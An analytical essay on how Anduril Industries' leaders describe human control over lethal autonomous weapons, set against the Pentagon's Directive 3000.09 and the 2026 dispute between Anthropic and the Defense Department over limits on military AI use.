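# Anduril Industries on human control over lethal autonomous weapons

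## The company, its spokesmen and the US rules on autonomous weapons

Anduril Industries is an American weapons company based in Costa Mesa, California. It builds armed drones, uncrewed aircraft, submarines, cruise missiles and air defenses, along with Lattice, the software that combines data from sensors and assigns tasks to the machines. According to *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (Rumage, 2026), Anduril develops its products with investors' money and offers them to the government finished, whereas a traditional contractor waits for the Pentagon to order a weapon and then develops it at public expense. This approach has allowed the company to grow quickly. According to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, revenue more than doubled in 2025 to $2.2 billion, and investors valued the company at $61 billion in May 2026. In March 2026, the US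 Army signed a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion.

Four people speak for Anduril on the use of lethal force. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual reality headset and founded Anduril with four others in 2017, is the best known and talks to the press most freely. People often take him for the chief executive, but Brian Schimpf, another founder and an engineer who came from the data company Palantir, has held that post since the start. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Luckey correcting this himself. Trae Stephens, also a founder, is executive chairman and a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Christian Brose, who is not a founder, is president and chief strategy officer. His duties include government relations and communications, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Chris Brose*, and he wrote *The Kill Chain*, a book on military technology.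 These roles matter when weighing what each man says, since Luckey does not run the company day to day and Brose is in charge of what it tells the government.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons distinguish between having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". To see the difference, suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy an enemy missile launcher, a large truck hidden in a valley. The attack requires finding the truck, identifying it, deciding to attack it, striking it and checking the result. Soldiers call these steps the kill chain.

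With a human in the loop, a drone searches a valley, spots a truck, classifies it as a launcher and waits for an operator's decision. The operator looks at the picture, judges whether the software classified the truck correctly and whether anyone else is too close, and approves an attack on that truck. The drone strikes, and the operator checks the wreck. If the operator never answers, or the radio link fails before the answer arrives, the drone does not attack.

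With a human on the loop, the operator switches on the drone, set to attack launchers in the valley. The drone finds the truck, identifies it and begins its attack without waiting for approval. The operator watches on a screen and can call the attack off. The operator's silence here allows the strike instead of preventing it, even if the operator is distracted or has only four seconds to study a blurred image.

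With a human out of the loop, the operator gives the same orders and launches the same drone, but nobody can step in once it is on its way, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio or the strike happens too fast for anyone to react. The operator finds out what the drone hit only afterwards, if at all. A human who starts on the loop can also end up out of it mid-mission, if the link to the drone fails and its designers have not programmed it to hold fire when that happens.

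In every version, a person ordered the mission, picked the valley, named the kind of target and launched the drone. The statement "a human decided to use force" is therefore true even of the out-of-the-loop attack, whether or not anyone looked at the particular truck before it blew up.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense uses different words in its own rules, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, but the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The department can rewrite the directive because it is department policy, not a statute. Congress has asked for notice and an explanation within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

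The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the warhead to the target, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

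The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons to a human on the loop, and the remaining autonomous weapons to a human out of the loop. This is a rough guide that can mislead in two ways. A company can truthfully say that a person watches its weapon and can stop it, even though the weapon is autonomous under US policy. And "semi-autonomous" does not guarantee that a person approved each strike. If the operator in the valley selects a column of six trucks, that column is a specific target group, so a semi-autonomous drone may attack trucks within it without asking about each one. If the operator orders an attack on any truck of a certain model, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, because the department does not accept a class or model of target as a specific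 group. Given such fine distinctions, it is unsurprising that, as Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "no one can agree on what 'autonomous weapons' means".

Under the directive's central standard, which covers both categories, designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the vagueness is deliberate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* described the phrase as a flexible standard, which US representatives have defended abroad in preference to fixed thresholds that might constrain operations.

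Some of the other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

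The testing requirements also apply to both categories, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. Developers must verify the hardware and software and try the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Later software changes require further tests. The department's stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than eliminate them, and it adds that by "safe" it does not mean a weapon that never fires.

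Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They judge the design and plans: whether the weapon will leave room for human judgment, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, how the developers will test it, and what a preliminary legal review found. For the second review, before fielding (operational use), the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then require demonstrated results, adequate training for operators and a completed legal review.

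A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for this purpose. So does an older weapon that a modification has made autonomous, which means that new software alone can bring a familiar machine before the reviewers. The department exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select and engage only "materiel" targets, that is, equipment.
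- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Jamming a drone's electronics would be an example.

The drone that hunts for the launcher by itself fits none of these exemptions, so it needs both approvals. A gun that shoots down drones diving on an air base is exempt from both if an operator is watching and can stop it. Both defensive exemptions require a human on the loop, and commanders need approval before using an exempt weapon for other purposes. Exempt weapons must still meet the design standard and pass the tests and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

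All these duties fall on the Defense Department, not its suppliers. Formal development begins after a preliminary design review at the earliest. A company that pays for its own prototypes, as Anduril does, can therefore do much of the work on an autonomous weapon before any of the reviewers has to examine it.

### No human in the loop required

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), who had worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, made this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* in May 2025. He wrote that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". He also rejected the belief that the directive bans some or all autonomous weapons. An article in Lawfare found that misperception both inside and outside the department, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrected news reports that had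 repeated it.

Horowitz said the policy does require an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who will answer for it. His examples show that this person need not approve each target. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under direct human control. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic and it engages them unaided. Horowitz said the human judgment lay in the commander's authorization and the operator's decision to switch the gun to automatic.

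Horowitz then imagined a missile with an AI seeker, launched at enemy aircraft where radio does not work. The missile would pick its target after launch, and nobody could overrule it. He considered the standard met because a commander would have authorized the attack and an operator would have fired the missile, as with today's radar-guided missiles. His harder case was a future robotic combat aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers. It would identify the bombers and launch missiles at them by itself, and the commander who sent it would be responsible. He was more cautious about a robotic tank, because the ground is cluttered and targets vary widely, and expected it to need close oversight and a narrow mission.

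The missile may conflict with another part of the directive, which Horowitz did not discuss. AI in weapons must follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That may mean only that the military can withdraw a faulty type of missile from service. If it means that the military can stop a missile in flight, Horowitz's example does not meet the requirement.

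Horowitz thought officials keep referring to a requirement that does not exist partly because senior people in a huge organization sometimes misstate its policy, and partly because "human in the loop" has two meanings. There is always a human in the loop at the operational level, because somebody approves the mission and sends the forces, but there may not be one at the tactical level, where a single weapon engages a single target. An official or executive who promises a human in the loop may mean that someone approves the mission, while the audience pictures a person approving each shot. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

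Horowitz wanted the armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons faster, and he regarded the loop language as an obstacle. His reading of the directive does not depend on that preference, since anyone can check it against the text. His proposal that officials talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of loops is more open to question. It would describe the policy more accurately, but it would not distinguish between the three versions of the attack on the launcher. A commander is responsible for the strike in all of them, including the one in which nobody could have stopped it.

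## Whether a person must make each decision to kill

Anduril's leaders all say that a person must be accountable for what a weapon does. But their statements on whether a person must also approve each attack differ between speakers, from year to year, and sometimes from one sentence to the next.

### The statements from 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, the journalist Kara Swisher asked Trae Stephens about the Altius, a drone that can circle an area and then dive on a target. Anduril had announced it the previous autumn as its first explosive weapon. In the interview, published as Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), Swisher checked that a person makes the decision. "Yeah, absolutely," Stephens said. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." He said Anduril's technology helps people decide well, which keeps an "accountable, responsible party in the loop"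 whenever a decision could lead to deaths. When Swisher objected that human judgment is flawed too, Stephens replied that people want someone to be responsible, and asked whom they could blame if a machine got it wrong. He did not argue that people make fewer mistakes than machines.

Brian Schimpf gave a different reason that May on a podcast from The Ringer. He wanted machines to do the mechanical work so that people could make informed decisions, because people understand politics and consequences "in a way that machines are always going to be limited". In NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), he said AI weapons were "not about taking humans out of the loop" and should make human decision-makers more effective and more accountable.

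Palmer Luckey took a different position at Pepperdine University in October 2024. According to Gizmodo, he criticized people who say a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, and asked what moral high ground there is in a landmine, which cannot tell what set it off. Later that month, an Anduril spokesperson told TechCrunch that Stephens had meant that someone should be accountable, not that a human should always make the decision.

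That explanation fits the second half of Stephens's answer to Swisher but not the first, in which he said that a person decides. The spokesperson's reading requires "these decisions" to mean only decisions about the Altius, which is possible, since Stephens added that the wider debate was complicated. The 2024 clarification is still the better guide to Anduril's position, because Stephens was talking off the cuff and the company had more than a year to consider what he should have said. Since the clarification, nobody can fairly quote the Swisher interview as a promise that a human will approve every attack by an Anduril weapon.

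Schimpf nevertheless came close to making such a promise in January 2025. In George and Schimpf's *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (2025), an interview for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said nobody was talking about "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies", which he called "a crazy version that nobody wants to have". He said the commander who uses a weapon is, and should be, accountable for its effects. He described a team of drones that would survey an airfield, find threats and ask a human whether to engage. But he also called the extent of automation a policy question to work out with the military, and he did not want to design anything that would rule out more advanced automation later.

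Four months earlier, Luckey had mocked the rule that Schimpf seemed to be endorsing, though the two may have meant different things. Right after Schimpf's remark, the conversation turned to the Terminator and machines with their own goals, which both speakers dismissed as far-fetched. If "full-blown AI deciding" means a machine that chooses its own reasons for fighting, Luckey does not want to build one either. But most listeners will take the phrase to mean a drone choosing whom to shoot.

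Luckey (2025) was more explicit in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a talk at the TED conference in April. "I love killer robots," he said when his interviewer raised the subject. He said that refusing technology that could lead to better results was an abdication of responsibility, and proposed asking of each use whether it is ethical and whether people are "taking responsibility for this use of force". His test requires people to be accountable for the use of force but does not require a person to make each decision.

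The next month, in CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, Luckey said that all Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" with which a human operator can intervene. This puts a human on the loop, where the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. It is also hard to reconcile with what he had said at TED, where he dismissed remote control because an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. A kill switch needs a link too. If the link fails, either the weapon carries on and the operator cannot stop it, or the weapon stops and an enemy can defeat it by jamming, which is the weakness Luckey wanted to remove.

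Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* quotes Luckey as saying on Fox News Sunday in December 2025 that "there's no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it lets people say they never let a robot decide who lives and who dies.

Christian Brose gave the most careful account in May 2026, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat pressed him on what Pentagon policy allows a weapon to do without a human decision (Douthat, 2026, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*). Brose replied that the policy does not forbid automating the kill chain or building a lethal autonomous weapon: "You're not not allowed to do that." He wanted neither a ban nor a race to match whatever adversaries build, and thought existing law, policy and military doctrine could govern the new weapons. He also said today's systems are not yet advanced enough to operate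 without human supervision.

That last reason, that the software is immature, differs from the ones Stephens and Schimpf gave in 2023 because it gives people a smaller role as the software improves. If people must decide because machines will always lack a grasp of politics and consequences, or because nobody can blame a machine, they must still decide however good the software becomes. Brose and Luckey, and Schimpf by 2025, treat the need for a human decision as depending on how good the technology is.

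### The landmine argument

Luckey has used the landmine comparison at Pepperdine, at TED and on CBS. Put together with what he said on Fox, it runs as follows:

1. Decisions to kill are so serious that a military must use the most accurate means it has.
2. A machine that can recognize its targets is more accurate than a crude weapon that cannot.
3. So there is no moral advantage in refusing to let a machine decide.

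Both premises are plausible. A mine that spares a school bus and destroys a tank is better than one that destroys both. But hardly anyone who wants a human in the loop is defending ordinary landmines. Those also explode without a person approving the attack, and most countries have renounced the anti-personnel kind by treaty. These critics would prefer a guided weapon whose operator looks at the target before approving the attack.

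Stephens told Swisher that the Altius lets an operator see the target before striking it, unlike the artillery that was cratering Ukrainian farmland and killing civilians. His example of precision was the 2022 strike in Kabul that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, with a missile that carried no explosive. The strike injured nobody else, and people had chosen the target. On CBS, Luckey described the choice as one between "smart weapons and dumb weapons", but the dispute is over whether smart weapons should need a person's approval before attacking.

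A machine can also recognize a target without having the authority to attack it. Software that can tell a bus from a tank can inform the operator, and can block the attack if the operator approves a strike on the bus by mistake. Suppose the software mistakes one bus in a hundred for a tank, and an operator who checks the picture independently misses one such mistake in ten. A weapon that fires only when both identify a tank will attack one bus in a thousand. It will also let more real tanks escape, because either the software or the operator can mistakenly reject one. Someone who cares above all about avoiding wrongful deaths should want both checks, and Luckey's first premise is no reason to remove the human one.

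Luckey has a much better argument when communications are jammed. Business Insider's *Anduril's Palmer Luckey slammed restrictions on AI use in the military* (2024) quoted him at Pepperdine asking what moral victory there is in "being forced to use larger bombs with more collateral damage" when autonomous weapons could get past Russian or Chinese jamming and strike precisely. A weapon that needs an operator's approval before attacking wouldn't work here, because the request would never reach the operator. If the commander is going to attack anyway, a small warhead that finds its target by itself may well kill fewer bystanders than a big one that flattens the area.

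The argument holds only in some cases. An operator can approve a bridge or a parked launcher before takeoff, and the weapon can then fly to that target through jamming without choosing anything. The machine has to choose only when the target moves or nobody has found it yet. Even then, the commander can decide not to attack. Luckey is right that this carries a risk. His TED talk imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and a military that holds its fire whenever the radio fails might lose such a war. But that argument rests on military necessity, and it needs different evidence from the claim that autonomous weapons spare more children.

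A second reply is that human approval may make matters worse. George and Schimpf discussed soldiers who are panicked, fearing for their lives, and have minutes to respond to several incoming drones. Schimpf said the response often takes three people, one on the radar, one on the camera and one on the trigger, and they lose time coordinating. Attackers also make grave errors under strain. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026), a former Army Ranger's case for human judgment, begins twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains. The machine should be compared with people in these conditions, not with an operator who is rested, well informed and unafraid. A robot can also let the other side shoot first, which is too dangerous for a soldier. But it can do so because no one is on board, and that would still be true if it needed a person's approval to shoot back.

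Supporting the second premise therefore requires data on how often a particular weapon misidentifies a particular kind of target, with and without a person checking. In a May 7 interview with Hoover Institution (2026), Luckey expressed confidence but gave no such data. He said that a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake make it impossible to mistake for a fishing boat, and that he would bet his life on every detection. He added that the AI in a fighter jet is nothing like a chatbot, because engineers can build it to respond the same way every time. That may be so, but a program can also make the same mistake every time. A warship is also about the easiest target he could have picked, because it is very large, looks distinctive, and doesn't require the weapon to recognize a person raising their hands to surrender.

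Luckey's colleagues sound less sure. Brose told Douthat that autonomous systems are "by nature very finicky", because they perceive the world differently in each new environment and need retraining. Schimpf pointed out that the adversary constantly tries to fool them. Luckey told the audience not to trust him, since he makes billions selling weapons, and to ask the Air Force unit that is flying his aircraft instead. That is sensible advice, but the unit's officers also have some interest in the answer, because their job is to make the aircraft useful.

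### Killing without anyone deciding to

Some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. According to CBS News, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them. In October 2023, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states for specific prohibitions and restrictions, according to Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. One defense of their view is that nobody should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them. A machine can classify what it detects, but it cannot understand what it means to end a life or decide that doing so would be wrong in a particular case.

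Luckey usually responds to such critics by asking whether they think NATO should have squirt guns or slingshots. At Pepperdine, he also blamed a "shadow campaign" by America's adversaries at the UN. Neither response answers the critics, because NATO would keep its missiles under restrictions on machines choosing human targets, and a restriction may be good even if Russia favors it for selfish reasons.

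A better answer is that war has never met the critics' standard. A gunner who shells a treeline kills people nobody has considered individually, and few of the critics would ban artillery. They can reply that the gunner judged, when firing, that there were soldiers in the treeline and no village behind it. A weapon that searches for hours delays that judgment until it finds a target, and by then no person may be in a position to make it. This objection is stronger the longer the weapon searches and the more can change in the meantime, so it is serious for a drone that roams a town all afternoon but weak for a missile that picks its target ten seconds after launch.

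Michael Horowitz's defense of weapons that nobody can call back has a similar limit. His caution about robotic tanks shows that he did not think someone's signature on an order was enough to let machines choose any target.

### Ship defenses and radar-hunting missiles

Luckey told the TED audience that autonomous weapons have existed for a long time, an argument he said he usually saves for journalists who warn against opening Pandora's box. The box, he said, "was opened a long time ago". He cited anti-radiation missiles, which the United States has used for decades to seek out the radars of air defense batteries; the Aegis combat system on American destroyers, which can lock on and fire totally autonomously; and the close-in guns on most ships, which shoot down incoming missiles and drones. He also cited older examples such as pit traps, spike traps and sea mines, all of which separate the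 making of a weapon from the moment it does violence.

The history refutes the common claim that autonomous weapons would cross a line no military has yet crossed. It also shows a problem with any sweeping ban. If no machine could ever fire without a person's approval, a ship's crew would have to approve each shot manually, even against a volley of missiles.

Letting machines select equipment as targets does not justify letting them select people. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar signal that civilians have no reason to transmit. The radar's crew can also switch it off, and the missile may then lose its target. An object flying at a warship at several hundred miles an hour is almost certainly a weapon, and the sailors on board can watch the gun and stop it. People are not so easy to identify. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and a soldier who drops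 the rifle or collapses from a wound becomes someone the law of war protects. To recognize that, the machine has to interpret what he is doing, which is much harder than detecting a radar. The Pentagon exempts some autonomous defenses from senior review, but only those that target equipment.

The distinction between targeting equipment and targeting people is not perfectly clear. An anti-radiation missile kills the crew beside the radar, and nobody has approved their deaths individually. Luckey could fairly say that the military already accepts machine-selected attacks in which people die. But in those attacks the machine selects an object, and the commander expects enemy soldiers to be near it. The traps and mines do select people, though crudely, but their long history is a poor defense of autonomous weapons because Luckey's other argument depends on how bad landmines are.

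There may now be a precedent for autonomous weapons killing people. TechRadar reported that Ukrainian officials had revealed their drones killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024, and called this the earliest reported case. Brose said in May 2026 that he did not think there was much automation on that battlefield yet, and that skilled pilots were flying most of the drones into their targets. A few recent strikes in a desperate war cannot show that killing people autonomously is long established and accepted, as ship defenses are.

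### Brose's two distinctions

Brose avoids most of these difficulties because he does not defend autonomy in general. He told Douthat that he would set "a far higher bar" for a machine sent out to hunt targets than for one that shoots down incoming missiles. His first reason was that people under missile attack are too slow to defend themselves, so insisting on a human decision could get them killed. His second was that the defensive machine is meant to protect human life, while the offensive one is sent to take it.

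The first reason is stronger than the second. A military can call almost any strike defensive, because even destroying a launcher in a valley protects whoever its missiles would have hit. Automation is justified in defending a base because the defender has only seconds to act and the target is a missile. Where either condition is missing, calling a system defensive does little to justify automating it. Brose himself said that air defense is spreading from single bases to "whole cities, whole regions", and that Anduril's software must tell a civilian airplane from a military one. Over a city with an open airport, one mistake by a defensive system can kill several hundred people, so the system should meet a standard as high as that for many offensive weapons.

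Brose also distinguishes ordinary places from what the US military calls areas of active hostilities. When the military declares such an area, it warns the world that the area is a war zone and that fishing boats, merchant ships and aircraft should stay out. American forces will use violence more readily there and may delegate more to machines. Brose said the declaration gives "much higher assurance" that the machines will not kill civilians or friendly troops.

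This is convincing at sea. Fishermen can leave, and few people live in the middle of the Pacific. But Brose's examples were all boats and aircraft, and the reasoning does not apply well on land. Many residents of a besieged city are too old, ill or poor to leave, or have nowhere to go, and they remain civilians whatever the military has announced. A declaration also cannot help a machine recognize a surrendering enemy. If commanders took the declaration as evidence that anyone still there is a fighter, the machines might kill more civilians than before.

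### The human as a rubber stamp

Douthat then objected that even if the military kept a rule that humans approve every offensive attack, the machines might work so fast that approval became a formality. He said no midlevel soldier would want to be the one who says no to the AI. Brose answered that it depended on context. "I absolutely can imagine a world where we build lethal autonomous weapons," he said, and use them as Douthat had described. He then turned to areas of active hostilities. He did not deny that human approval could become a formality, and he suggested no way to prevent it.

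Earlier in the interview he had offered a partial remedy, which he thought necessary for the ethical use of robotic aircraft. A pilot would fly alongside three to five of them, close enough to stay in contact despite jamming. Luckey told CBS News that he would like one person to command a hundred. If each aircraft requires approval once every ten minutes, a pilot with five gets a request every two minutes, while a commander with a hundred gets one every six seconds, which is too little time to look into any of them. Luckey effectively conceded this at TED, where he said that wars on this scale do not allow one person per machine.

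The second check has no benefit if the operator approves whatever the software proposes. In the earlier example, the weapon attacked one bus in a thousand because the operator caught nine of every ten mistakes the software made. An operator who simply trusts the software catches none, so the rate goes back to one in a hundred, even though a human is still formally in the loop.

The soldier is then worse off than if nobody had asked for a decision. Stephens wanted a person in the loop so that people could hold someone responsible for mistakes. But it is unfair to blame an operator who had six seconds, saw only what the software chose to display and expected a reprimand for refusing. Responsibility belongs with whoever decided that one person should handle a hundred aircraft, which may be the commander or the officials who bought the system years before.

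Militaries could test whether their operators are really deciding by slipping false targets into exercises, such as a bus that the software has labeled as a launcher. They could count how many the operators reject when supervising five, twenty and a hundred aircraft. If operators stop noticing the false targets at a given number of aircraft, they are no longer making each decision to kill at that number, even if the rules require them to.

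## Who should set the limits on autonomous weapons

Anduril's leaders give different answers on whether a person must approve each attack, but they largely agree that elected government, not the company that makes the weapon, should decide how much human control a weapon needs.

### What Schimpf asked Congress for

Brian Schimpf addressed Congress twice in late 2023. His September testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023), was about purchasing. He urged the subcommittee to have the Pentagon run frequent contests between finished products and give the winners large production contracts. He said that a manually flown drone can need a crew of a dozen and that autonomy can "reverse that equation", but he did not say how much those few people should still decide.

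That December, in a statement for a Senate forum on AI and national security, he called for the military to field AI at scale. He also asked for rules on how the military uses AI systems instead of how companies develop them, and for officials to include industry when they write those rules.

There is a good case for regulating how autonomous weapons are used. A drone may be safe to send after launchers in an empty desert but reckless to send into a town, and software that identifies trucks can help a rescue team as well as a bomber. Officials also learn what a weapon can do by testing it, so a rule written before the weapon is built may be badly wrong.

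But designers determine much of the human control over a weapon long before anyone uses it. They decide whether a drone can wait for approval, what it does when the radio link fails, and what the operator sees before deciding. If they leave out a way to call off an attack, no rule on use can add one, and the military can only choose not to use the drone. Directive 3000.09 therefore covers both design and use. Taken literally, Schimpf's principle would abolish the senior review before formal development and keep the one before fielding.

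He could reply that strict rules on use already restrain designers, since no company wants to spend its own money on a weapon the military may not be allowed to fire. That is probably true in peacetime but less reliable in a war, when officials may have ten thousand finished drones in a warehouse and nothing else to send.

### Brose's reading of Pentagon policy

Anduril does not appear to have named Directive 3000.09 in any public statement. Christian Brose came closest in his interview with Douthat, where he called "the actual policy" serious but quite broad and stressed that it does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons.

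Brose is right that the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, as Michael Horowitz's account of it confirms. But a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself still needs both senior approvals, unless the deputy secretary waives them.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires an approved weapon to get both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original review no longer covers it. A drone approved for hunting launchers in the desert would probably need both approvals again before it hunted trucks in a city. This matters for Anduril because Brose told Douthat that the company adds new sensors and rebuilds whole systems all the time.

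Brose did not mention the senior review, but he said that all new military technology goes through training and testing. He also said that people misjudge the Pentagon if they expect it to send unproven machines into battle, because that would endanger its own troops too.

Outsiders cannot easily check how demanding the review is. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or officials had waived it. After the 2023 rewrite, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

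### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over who should set limits on the military's use of AI. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could not "in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon held that a private contractor should not dictate how the government uses what it buys.

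On February 27, Hegseth directed that Anthropic be labeled a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. OpenAI and xAI made their own agreements with the Pentagon. Angelo (2026) reported in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that by March 6, Anthropic was planning to challenge the label in court while continuing to negotiate.

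Palmer Luckey sided with the Pentagon. He said such decisions must stay "in the hands of the people", and that anyone who wants a defense company to go beyond what the law and elected leaders require is really asking for a "corporatocracy". He would let the US government decide whom he sold to. Angelo quotes him as saying that corporate executives would otherwise have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy".

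Brose reached a similar conclusion more gently. He told Douthat that there was "plenty of blame to go around", but that Anthropic had gone wrong by trying to dictate how its technology was used. He said working for the government is "kind of an all-or-nothing venture". A company that doesn't trust the government to follow the law should walk away, a choice he called "absolutely ethically supportable". But in his view, a company should not sell weapons to the Pentagon and then forbid it to fire them in Yemen or pass them to Israel or Taiwan.

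Brose explicitly defends a company's right to walk away. Luckey seems to disagree, since he objected to companies being choosier than the law requires about whom they work with.

### The argument from democratic authority

Their shared argument is roughly that decisions about lethal force belong to people whom voters can remove. A supplier that restricts how the military uses its product takes part of that decision for itself, though nobody elected it. They conclude that the supplier should accept whatever limits the government sets.

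The first premise is hard to dispute, since an executive answers to investors and few people would want Luckey to decide which countries the United States may defend. But Brose's examples are all about choosing wars and allies, which a limit on autonomy doesn't have to restrict. Suppose a company sells drones on the published condition that an operator approves every attack on a person. The president can still send those drones to any war and lend them to any ally. The government can also refuse the condition and buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it signed with Anthropic's competitors.

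Brose's exception for companies that walk away makes his position harder to defend. If a company can honorably walk away, which denies the government every use of its product, it is odd to treat selling the product with one use prohibited as an attack on democracy.

He reasonably replies that a company that leaves also gives up its influence. A company that stays may become indispensable and then start interpreting its own conditions. Someone has to decide in the middle of a battle whether a new targeting mode counts as "fully autonomous", and it should not be the supplier's lawyers. According to Angelo, Anthropic's partnership with the Pentagon was once exclusive, so the worry about dependence had some basis. If only one company makes a working interceptor, its terms of sale nearly determine national policy.

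This reply justifies restrictions on some kinds of supplier control. A company should not be able to switch off weapons remotely during a war, and both sides should agree on what any condition means before they sign. But the reply does not show that every condition is illegitimate. The law does not oblige a company to do everything it permits, and a company that sets stricter limits on its own conduct is not taking over the legislature's role.

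A manufacturer also has knowledge that the government needs. If Anduril's engineers find that a drone often mistakes farmers carrying tools for soldiers carrying rifles, telling the Pentagon not to use it against people is a warning about the product. Brose's remark that today's systems still need human supervision was a similar warning. Such warnings are honest engineering, but a company that is free to give them already has a part in setting the limits, even though the government makes the final decision.

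### The company's part in writing the rules

Anduril also tries to influence the limits it promises to respect. Schimpf asked for industry to be included when officials write the rules. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements from the Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum on Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a participant, along with the chief executives of Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton and the head of the Aerospace Industries Association. It also lists lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, so the senators heard from people outside the industry too.

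A company can argue over a rule before the government adopts it and obey it afterwards without hypocrisy. Most citizens and companies do the same, and officials would write worse rules if they never spoke to engineers. But "in the hands of the people" is an incomplete description of who sets the limits. Anduril could send its chief executive to the Senate, which is access most people don't have, and Schimpf asked for regulation to exclude development, which is Anduril's own part of the work.

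Anduril also gives up little by deferring to the government while the government wants more autonomous weapons. Its promise to defer would mean more if the company kept it after Congress imposed a limit that Anduril disliked and that cost it a large contract.

### How much the people have decided

Luckey spoke of what "legislators and elected leaders say", but legislators have mostly let the Pentagon decide how much control a person must have over a weapon. The defense secretary can replace its directive without a vote. Officials will not discuss which weapons they have reviewed, so voters may never learn of results they would dislike.

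Anduril's defenders can answer that this is how representative government normally works. Voters elect a president, the Senate confirms the president's officials, and Congress controls the money and can overrule the department. A rule these officials make is still more democratic than one a company's board makes. That is a good answer to anyone who wants suppliers, not the government, to set the rules, but it gives the public no assurance that the rules will be strict enough.

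Douthat pressed this point at the end of his interview, saying that long wars tend to break down moral limits on new weapons, as happened with poison gas in the First World War and the bombing of cities in the Second. He asked whether Brose feared the same for autonomous weapons. Brose said it would be irresponsible not to. He added that what people will condone changes with their circumstances, that elected representatives would have to make those decisions, and that "we pray they get them right". This is candid, but it means that Anduril offers no limit of its own when the government's limits are most likely to weaken.

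### The rules as of December 2026

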